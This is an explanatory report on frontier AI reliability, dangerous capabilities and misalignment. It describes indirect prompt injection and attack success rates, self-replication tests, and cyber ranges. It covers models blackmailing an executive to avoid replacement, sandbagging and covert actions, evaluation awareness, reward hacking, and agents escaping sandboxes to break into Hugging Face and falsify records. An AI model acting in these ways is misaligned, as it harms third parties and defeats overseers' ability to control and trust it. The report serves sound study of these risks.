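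The most thorough recent study, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), found that reliability had improved less than ability. It ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five times on each of 165 research tasks and 26 τ-bench airline tasks. It left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in them. A model's consistency on a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs in which it succeeds. Five successes or five failures give 1, and four successes out of five give 0.36. Consistency scores remained low even for the latest models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

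This measure can penalize improvement. A model that always fails a task gets a perfect score, while a successor that succeeds four times in five gets 0.36. For a customer, the chance of several successes in a row is more useful. But the study also found weaknesses that don't depend on this formula. Several models did worse when the researchers only reworded a request, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". Most of them coped well with broken tools.

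Rabanser and colleagues also asked each model, after each task, how confident it was that it had succeeded. Recent models, especially Claude, were much better calibrated, meaning that they succeeded on about 80% of the tasks they rated at 80%. But a well-calibrated model may still be unable to point out its own mistakes. If a model succeeds at 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but a supervisor can't tell from its reports which results to check. On the research tasks, newer models were hardly better than old ones at rating their failures lower than their successes.

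*An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, December 2026) describes Humanity's First Exam, a new Google DeepMind test that scores models on whether they get easy questions right every time. The best model, from one of Google's rivals, scored 92.4%, which presumably means it failed at least once on about one easy question in 13.

### Instructions from strangers

An agent that reads web pages, e-mails or documents can come across text written to redirect it. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Suppose the online shop asks an agent to summarise its customer reviews, and one "review" is an instruction to do something else. The harness puts the request and the reviews into the same text, and the model processes all of it as tokens. Ordinary software keeps commands apart from data, so a customer's name in a spreadsheet can't delete the file. A language model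 has no such barrier. It relies only on its training to recognise whose instructions to follow, and that training has also made it very responsive to instructions.

The reporters who tested Anthropic's shop in 2025 succeeded with a cruder version of the same trick, a forged document. By late 2026 models differed enormously in how well they resisted. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that the testing company Gray Swan tried 15 kinds of attack and put the probability of success at 94.3% for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon. Claude models resisted almost as well as Google's, and open models generally did worse than closed ones.

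According to Tom's Hardware, Google claimed that Carbon had resisted every attempt on Gray Swan's benchmark. Gray Swan's figure of 2.5% is safer to use, because Gray Swan pays for its public assessments itself and controls their conclusions. The two results may also come from different sets of attacks.

A 2.5% chance is not very low for an attacker who can try repeatedly. If that is the chance per attempt and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of 40 succeeds is 64% (1 − 0.975⁴⁰). Planting text on 40 web pages costs almost nothing. The damage depends on what the agent is allowed to do. An agent that can only write summaries will produce a bad summary, while one with access to e-mail and payments could leak data or spend money. The shop can limit the damage by requiring a person to approve every payment, but the agent then saves less time.

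### Pictures, space and robots

The models' near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI don't necessarily show that they see well, because a tester can give them the grids as rows of numbers, with an exact value for each cell. A photograph is harder. A model typically cuts it into small squares and converts each into numbers that it processes with the text. That is usually enough to recognise a bathroom, but judging whether the bath would block the door takes exact positions and a sense of depth.

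*A Definition of AGI* gave GPT-5 only four of the ten points for visual processing. GPT-5.5 still had this weakness in mid-2026, as the misshapen 3D model behind its attractive picture of a bathroom shows. An image generator can make a convincing picture without working out where everything is, but a 3D model has to be right from every side.

Robots also have to handle touch. The web contains trillions of words but very few records of how hard a hand should grip a wet glass. A robot can't practise as easily as a program can run tests on code, because real attempts take time and can break things.

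Factories are the easiest place for robots to start, because engineers can choose the lighting, the containers and the robot's position, and the same parts come past all day. PYMNTS reported that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in November 2026 with a 96% success rate. That is better evidence than a staged demonstration, but if the figure is per part, a line that handles 1,000 parts in a shift would have about 40 failures to correct.

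The 96% is weak evidence of how well a robot would do housework, because a robot in a home has to deal with whatever is lying about. Even in simulation, where nothing is really wet or tangled, none of the models that controlled a humanoid robot that month got laundry into the washing machine.

### Passing the exam and failing the patient

These failures make it hard to predict what a model can do from what it has already done. In the same autumn that GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of the hardest FrontierMath problems, Full Fact's chatbots gave conflicting years for a football final. Employers rely on the fact that a person who can do a harder task can usually do an easier one too, but this is a poor guide to what models can do.

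Models routinely pass tests modelled on the American medical licensing exam, but Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, found that they did much worse at decisions about cancer treatment. The researchers gave nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 2,005 such decisions. At least one of the nine models was right on only 57.9% of them.

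That total mixes two different tests. For 419 of the items, the right answer was the treatment that a doctor had given in a published case of colorectal cancer. Doctors tend to publish unusual cases, so a model could be marked wrong for recommending the standard treatment, even if that was good advice. In 66.4% of these cases, no model matched the doctor. The other 1,586 items come from American treatment guidelines and are better evidence. On 35.7% of those, all nine models failed.

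Some of the guideline failures may also be artefacts of the scoring method. A program scored the answers partly by how many words they shared with the guideline, which could penalise a correct answer that used different words. Two cancer specialists checked a sample of 225 items and mostly agreed with its scores, so the scoring method probably doesn't explain failures on a third of the items.

The models did worst when they had to work out which part of the guideline applied before choosing a treatment. For a patient with liver cancer and a damaged liver, for example, a doctor first uses the stage of the disease to decide between surgery, a transplant and drugs. In an exam question, that choice has usually been made already. In 348 other items, the correct response was to ask for a missing fact, such as the result of a genetic test that shows whether a drug can work. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1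 Pro Preview were three to five times as likely as the other seven models to recommend action when they should have asked for more information, and they scored no higher overall.

In 3% to 9% of the items, a model's reasoning contained the correct next step but its final answer was different, so better medical knowledge would not have helped. Zhang and colleagues conclude that fixing the failures the models share probably requires a different design, not just more training data. Their study tested neither remedy, however, and its newest models date from April 2026. They advise having the system pass a case to a doctor when it reaches the limit of its competence, but that depends on the model detecting the limit. A hospital couldn't solve this by consulting all nine models, because on more than a third of the guideline questions none of them answered correctly.

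## Which dangerous tasks can they carry out?

An unreliable model can still be dangerous, because an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. Researchers who worry about catastrophe test four abilities in particular: attacking computer systems, helping people make biological weapons, changing people's minds, and spreading to machines that the developer doesn't control. Much of the public evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested frontier models since November 2023.

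### A simulated break-in

AISI's hardest hacking tests use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with weaknesses for an attacker to find. One range imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with a foothold inside and must complete 32 steps in sequence to take over the whole network. AISI first estimated that a human expert would need 14 hours and later raised the estimate to 20.

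*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 attack steps and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. This required no skill from the person running the model. The best single run completed 22 steps.

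In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the simulation, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, while Opus 4.6 completed 16 with the same budget of 100 million tokens. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI reported that a later version of Mythos Preview finished six of ten runs and GPT-5.5 finished three. Ten attempts are too few to rank these models, because three successes in ten could reflect a true success rate of anywhere from about 7% to 65%. In July, The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed the whole simulation.

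Progress on AISI's other range, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, was just as abrupt. The best models of February 2026 averaged fewer than two steps, and a few months later the newer version of Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten runs.

AISI also calculates an 80% time horizon from a larger set of short tasks, in the same way as METR. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon doubled every eight months, or a little less than threefold growth a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Leaving out any one model kept that estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend implied, but AISI can't say by how much, because only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

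No developer can monitor or block what people do with an open-weight model once they have downloaded it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that the best open-weight model it had tested, GLM-5.2, matched closed models released four months earlier on the short tasks and seven months earlier on the 32-step network. If that gap stayed the same, open-weight models would match the April version of Mythos Preview by about the end of 2026. AISI warns that the past gap doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat such a large jump. Cost is unlikely to stop an attacker, since a full-length run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

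### What a network without defenders leaves out

The simulated network has no security team or defensive software, and models are not penalised for setting off alarms. A completed run is therefore good evidence that a model, once inside, can plan and carry out a long attack on a small, weakly defended network like those of many real organisations.

The same run is poor evidence of how a model would do against a company with competent defenders. If they had a 5% chance of catching and stopping the intruder at each of the 32 steps, a model that would otherwise finish 30% of its runs would finish only about 6% (0.3 × 0.95³²). A careful attacker could lower the risk at each step by moving quietly, but the range gives a model no reason to do so.

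*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, reports that Astra succeeded in all its simulated network attacks, compared with 94% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was hardly any better at avoiding detection, scoring 52% to Sol's 51%. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, although its successes did not extend to fully hardened targets, which are set up to leave an attacker as few openings as possible.

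The consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 models against a defended company network. Only Claude Mythos got from first access to full control, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. Others might get further with good supporting software, which Booz Allen deliberately left out. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so successful runs need the same kind of review as METR's.

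Real companies' systems are within reach of some models, as the unauthorised break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 proved.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Criminals and spies can use a model without leaving it to work alone. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious use of Claude. Its report two months later, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), blamed a group that Anthropic believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Morris's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack*, the group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into several.

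Anthropic claimed that AI had done 80% to 90% of the work in a cyber espionage campaign. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reports that Dan Tentler, co-founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted this and wanted to see the logs. Outsiders can't check the percentage without them.

Even a correct percentage would be a poor measure of autonomy. If people perform only 100 of an operation's 1,000 actions, those 100 may include choosing the targets and deciding when to go further. Anthropic's full report describes the operations as autonomous "with human supervision".

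The break-ins matter more than the percentage. No model could finish AISI's 32-step test network in 2025, yet people guiding one of that year's models broke into real organisations. A model that fails the test may therefore still be dangerous when skilled people guide it.

### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

Models overtook human biologists on written tests some time ago. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares them with experts who hold PhDs or have similar experience. The experts scored 38% on open-ended biology questions, and the best models scored up to 60% higher in relative terms, or about 61%. The gap was wider on questions about biology experiments that had gone wrong, where the experts scored 44% and the best models did almost 90% better.

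AISI also had people without a scientific background write a laboratory plan for recovering a virus. Those who used a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). For example, if 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded, 54% of the model group would have succeeded.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) found, in the largest randomised trial of its type, that carrying out such a plan is much harder. The trial recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 77 of them could use the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked alone, with goals but no instructions, on tasks that together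 imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless type of virus.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models might therefore have cut the success rate to about a quarter or multiplied it by 2.6. The interval is wide because only nine people succeeded. Two more successes in the group with models would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to 1.18.

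Hong and colleagues had planned the trial for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Its finding of "no significant difference" therefore doesn't show whether the assistant was useless or fairly helpful.

Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. In the easiest core task, growing cells, 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, and the group with models succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models made people 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

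The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices had no way to tell. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it. In AISI's own laboratory studies, novices who used the model more were more likely to succeed, though this may be because the keenest participants asked more questions. Hong and colleagues found no such relationship.

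These findings don't show how much the models of late 2026 could help a novice. The participants mainly had models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 arrived about two weeks before the end. No comparable trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared, and the effort required is likely one reason. The participants worked about 23,000 hours in total, and the results came out six months after the last session, by which time developers had replaced the models. With success rates this low, a new trial would need about 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences, but novices would still need practice to keep their hands steady and recognise healthy cells. The trial also left out obtaining the materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

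### Persuasion

Persuasion is much quicker to test, because a conversation takes minutes and almost everyone can finish one. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026), a study led by researchers at AISI and the University of Oxford, collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of its four experiments, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a model or a human for about 14 minutes without being told which, and then rated the proposal again. The table gives the effect on their agreement, compared with people who had chatted with a model about something non-political.

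| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and earned more if they persuaded more. During the coaching, they practised against the model that had beaten them and could look up what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

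The models seem to have won mostly by writing more. They sent 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the models to human length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect well, and true and false claims were about equally effective. People's sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false. The experiment may exaggerate the models' advantage over real campaigners, though, because it stopped the humans from pasting in text they had prepared.

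In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 professional canvassers tried to get people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The model raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for the canvassers.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation. Among those who answered, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was undetectable after four and a half months.

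Two points could matter in a close election if a campaign reached enough voters, but these participants had agreed to take part and were paid, whereas an ordinary voter can ignore the message. Hackenburg and colleagues also mention the risk that a misaligned system could influence the people who are supposed to check it. Those people would talk to it many times, and the study did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

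### Copying itself

A model that ran on machines outside its developer's control would be hard to shut down. AISI's *RepliBench*, from April 2025, lists four abilities a model would need to run this way. The model would have to obtain a copy of its own parameters, get the money or computing power to run them, install the copy on the new machines, and keep it running when people try to regain control. AISI tested each ability separately in a closed environment, mostly with simulated banks, cloud providers and other services.

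The tests contain 20 groups of tasks. On 15 of them, the best model of early 2025 had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and on 9 this was true even of the hardest versions. This standard is lenient, since a 7% chance of success per attempt is enough to meet it if the attempts are independent. On a selection of 11 groups, success rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% in the summer of 2025, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

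The models were good at renting computers and paying in cryptocurrency. They failed completely at the type of identity check banks use, and they struggled to get past realistic protections on the parameters or to set up copies that would last. In the summer of 2025, installing the copy and keeping it running were still the weak points. To copy itself, a model also has to complete all four parts in a row without anyone noticing. With a 60% chance at each part, it would succeed only 13% of the time. AISI's versions of the tasks are also simpler than the real ones.

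Some failures may not reflect a lack of ability. In some cases, models recognised that they were in a simulation and refused to continue, while others claimed to have finished without doing anything. By December 2025, AISI had seen no evidence of a model spontaneously trying to copy itself.

These results predate the models that finished the 32-step network. Stealing well-protected parameters is itself a computer attack, so later models are probably better at it than those tested in 2025. They would still need large amounts of specialised hardware to run on, more than a few hacked laptops could provide.

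### "Cannot rule out" and "demonstrated"

These partial tests are better at ruling out an ability than at proving it. AISI reasons that a model that can't do the parts of a task probably can't do the whole, but a model that can do every part may still fail at the whole.

Developers rely on similar reasoning when they turn test results into danger thresholds. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, defines levels of dangerous ability in advance, including for AI that speeds up AI research, and a model that reaches a level needs stronger safeguards. For computer attacks, OpenAI first treated a model as "High" in February 2026. That was GPT-5.3-Codex, and its system card describes the decision as a precaution. The level above is "Critical", which OpenAI applies to a model that meets either of two conditions:

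- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, and develop working attacks on them, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out a new type of attack on hardened targets from start to finish when someone gives it only a broad goal.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, which was then unreleased. Astra had done too well in preliminary tests for the company to argue that it lacked that level of ability. "Cannot rule out" is not evidence that a model has the ability. The biology trial is inconclusive in a similar way, because its interval includes both no benefit and a 2.6-fold benefit. A developer still has good reason to add safeguards at that point, because an attack could happen before there is proof.

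In September, OpenAI declared that Astra had met the critical cyber threshold. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws in an internal test. In separate tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the underlying computer, and it gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary account.

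These are demonstrations, though OpenAI chose the tests and judged the results itself. One browser and one operating system are also fewer than the "many" systems in its definition. In its safety overview, OpenAI writes that Astra can attack many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step", which allows more human help than "without human intervention". But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Both findings can be right if OpenAI's testers gave Astra better tools or more access, and OpenAI makes its claim conditional on "the right tools and access".

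## Do they stay within their instructions?

OpenAI's claim about Astra concerns what the model can do when someone asks it to attack. Researchers measure this kind of ability by telling a model to break in and counting its successes. Whether a model attacks without being asked is a separate question. To measure that tendency, researchers give the model some other job, leave a break-in possible, and count how often it breaks in anyway. Misalignment is the field's term for a tendency to act against the wishes of the developer or user.

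Even a rare tendency matters when a company runs many agents. If a model oversteps its instructions in one run out of 1,000, a tester who watches 100 runs has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.999¹⁰⁰). A company that launches 20,000 agents should expect about 20 cases.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

The best-known evidence of 2025 came from invented situations. In one test, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 fictional e-mails in which an engineer planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude threatened to expose the affair in 84% of runs, even when the e-mails described the replacement as more capable and sharing Claude's values, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*.

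Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic extended the test to 16 models from several developers in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). Each model ran as an e-mail agent at an invented company, with a goal such as promoting American competitiveness. It then learned that an executive who was having a secret affair was about to replace it with a model that had a different goal. In 100 runs each, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive 96% of the time, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%. The models almost never resorted to blackmail when there was neither a conflict of goals nor a threat of replacement. An instruction not to use personal information as leverage made blackmail less common, but Opus 4 still resorted to it in 37% of runs.

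These percentages don't predict how often a real assistant will blackmail anyone. Lynch and colleagues deliberately blocked the harmless ways for the model to reach its goal, and they knew of no case of a model blackmailing someone in actual use.

### Covert actions, before and after training

Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, studied a broader class of behaviour in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters for its task. In one test, o3 found a document saying that OpenAI would not release a model that did too well at chemistry, and gave some wrong answers on purpose.

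The researchers then trained the models to read a short set of rules against such behaviour and reason about them before acting. Across 26 tests that differed from the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell about thirtyfold, from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. At a rate of 0.4%, a million jobs would still produce 4,000 covert actions.

Part of the improvement may not carry over to real use. After the training, the models wrote more often that they were probably being tested. When the researchers altered the chain of thought to strengthen that belief, the rate of covert actions fell, and when they weakened it, the rate rose.

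### When a model recognises a test

This recognition, called evaluation awareness, also affected the blackmail experiment. When Lynch and colleagues had Opus 4 first decide whether the situation was real, it used blackmail in 55% of the runs it judged real and 6.5% of those it judged to be tests.

Tests can greatly understate how often a model acts covertly if the model can recognise them. Suppose a model acts covertly in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and 0.5% of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, testers will measure a rate of 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 10%, or about 1.5%, while the rate in real use will be close to 10%. Making the test longer doesn't help, because the error comes from the model behaving differently when it recognises a test, not from chance.

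Testers can check a model's chain of thought for signs that it is underperforming on purpose. In its 2025 assessment of GPT-5, METR had an AI system review the model's reasoning and concluded that it was unlikely to be doing so. This method is becoming less effective now that models such as Astra can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

### The case of the signing chimpanzee

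Some researchers doubt that the experiments reveal much about the models. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), written mostly at AISI, compares the experiments with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers who were fond of a chimpanzee called Nim thought he was making sentences. When they reviewed the videotapes, they found he was mostly copying his teachers.

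Summerfield and colleagues see the same mistakes in research on AI "scheming". Researchers retell striking anecdotes, leave out control conditions, and use words such as "wants" and "pretends" to describe outputs, which assumes intentions they should prove. In some tests, researchers also tell the model to achieve its goal at all costs, so apparent ruthlessness may be obedience. The blackmail scenario has a similar weakness. Language models learn to continue text, and in fiction a secret affair revealed just before a shutdown usually matters to the plot, so the model may have used the affair because the story seemed to call for it.

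The criticism about controls applies to some studies more than others. Lynch and colleagues varied the threat and the goal separately, and either one alone was enough to make some models resort to blackmail. Blackmail would also harm the executive even if the model was playing a part.

Still, the explanation matters for predicting where models will behave badly. If they are only following the script of a dramatic story, bad behaviour should be rare in dull technical work. But if training has taught them to get a good score by any available means, we should expect bad behaviour in such work when it is scored.

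### How training can reward cheating

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring rule. The discount bug from earlier shows how a model learns to do this. Suppose the model attempts eight repairs. Two fix the bug, and a third instead adds a line that returns $72 whenever someone orders $100 of goods with those two discount codes. All three pass the tests, so training strengthens the steps that led to the cheat as much as the steps that led to the real repairs.

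The problem is worse with broken tasks. If the tests contradict each other, for example, no honest repair can pass. One cheat among eight attempts then gets a weight of 0.875 instead of 0.625, and training pushes the model away from the seven honest failures. As with hallucinations, the model gets no reward for admitting that it can't do the task.

METR detected many cases of cheating by GPT-5 in 2025. The cheats have since become more elaborate. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent told to recreate a software package. It broke into the original through the testing system, copied it and received a high reward. OpenAI found that a training run that contributed to one of its internal research models reinforced attempts to probe the surrounding systems, which became more common during the run. In July 2026 that model led the attack on Hugging Face,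 a platform where developers share models and data.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI had given the agents a hacking test called ExploitGym. In each task, the agent had to exploit a known flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous the models could be, so it ran them without the safeguards used in its public products. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some were impossible because nobody could use the flaw in the way the task required.

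From 8 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone and without internet access. Several found ways around both restrictions. One agent with an impossible task left a request for help where others could read it, and this grew into a message board. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on it, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI reports that the 198 unsolved tasks make up only 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

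Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. They had also read the published description of ExploitGym and believed the scorer would check how each agent had obtained its flag, so hundreds of them began making a cheat look legitimate. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others passed on parts of theirs.

The agents targeted Hugging Face to look for records of other ExploitGym runs. On 11 July they gained control of some of its servers. About 700 agents joined the attack, including more than 90% of the 533 that had already been active on the board for at least four hours. They eventually ran code on dozens of servers and took a limited amount of private data.

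Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. OpenAI's own account gives more weight to looking up solutions. Wijk and colleagues' explanation fits the timing better, because the agents already had their flags before the attack. The attack couldn't have improved their scores, since OpenAI's version of the test never checked how an agent got its flag and the cheat from the first evening would have passed.

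Many agents attacked Hugging Face even though they knew the rules. They wrote that the attack was outside their task or unethical, but went ahead because they thought it would help the other agents. One agent hesitated to harm a real company without authorisation. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation. A few refused to take part, and some acted to stop the transfer of private data.

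The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own work. At least 20% expressed interest in doing so, and 96 of roughly 1,300 records, about 7%, contained altered entries. The reasoning that Wijk and colleagues read was always about fooling the automatic scorer, never about deceiving people. The alterations were small tests, but the researchers could have missed better ones. They had six days at OpenAI, relied on often-unreliable AI agents to read most of the material, and could not run the main model themselves. OpenAI could also redact their report, though they say they noted any important removals.

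### OpenAI's response and the pauses

OpenAI had warnings as early as late May, when one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. The security staff, who didn't know about the message board, repaired the affected system, and the tests resumed. After the Hugging Face attack, agents spent another week breaking into OpenAI's own research systems before an alert on 19 July led to their discovery. Senator Josh Hawley called the continued testing "reckless", according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*.

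OpenAI isolated the model responsible and began to require automatic chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above is trained or tested with tools. It is also expanding training that rewards models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely, which addresses the incentive directly. OpenAI says its current monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, though this is partly hindsight because it used the incident to improve them.

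The tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual harness and instructions. Customers are therefore much safer than the July events suggest. The agents inside a developer's own laboratory remain the bigger concern. METR's president, Chris Painter, told senators that agents do too much, too fast, for people to supervise them in detail, so companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems, as Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*.

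OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). On 20 September, an agent in training got around a restriction on internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, so the delay to new products was short.

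### Simulations that were real

Anthropic's agents, like OpenAI's, attacked real targets. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three outside organisations during hacking tests, and it later found a fourth case, from January 2026, that its first search had missed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the test instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million records that a first scan had flagged, so the result depends on how well one Claude model can spot another's misconduct.

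Evaluation awareness had the opposite effect here from the one in the blackmail experiment, where models behaved better when they thought they were being tested. In a hacking test, a model that believes everything is simulated has a reason to attack whatever it can reach.

The false instructions excuse much of the models' behaviour, but Anthropic does not blame them for all of it. In a letter to Congress, it had called the incidents a consequence of the misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". It later retreated from that statement, according to a critic quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) names two faults in the models themselves: a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and motivated reasoning, in which a model might, for example, explain away signs that a target is real.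 The same post mentions a case that involved no misconfiguration. AISI had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

### A task or a lasting aim?

These incidents are much harder to dismiss than the blackmail experiments. Nobody wrote a story for the agents to complete, the targets were real, and the same thing happened in hundreds of runs. They show that leading models will sometimes take serious, unwanted actions to finish a task, even after writing that they shouldn't.

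The attack does not establish that any model has a lasting aim to gain power. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's technical account, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents' written reasoning kept returning to the scorer, and their interest in Hugging Face dropped after many runs had ended and the attack had turned up nothing useful about the scorer. An agent with a lasting aim to gain power would have had reason to keep its access.

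Some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and collected passwords and access because these might be useful to the group. Others risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the rest, which a model that cared only about its own score would not do. Both behaviours could be habits from training in which agents work as a team, which OpenAI suspects also explains the unauthorised communication. But they also look like the first steps of what people fear, since access and allies are useful for almost any goal.

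The evidence can't settle the question yet. Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to examine whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances or how training had produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR argues that a thorough inquiry would let outsiders run the models involved, try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations and search the training data. In a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last such warning.

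Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, argues that harm from known misalignment in its models is likely to be limited and that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely. It lists evaluation awareness among the things that could make this wrong. The overall risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low", according to a blog post on the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

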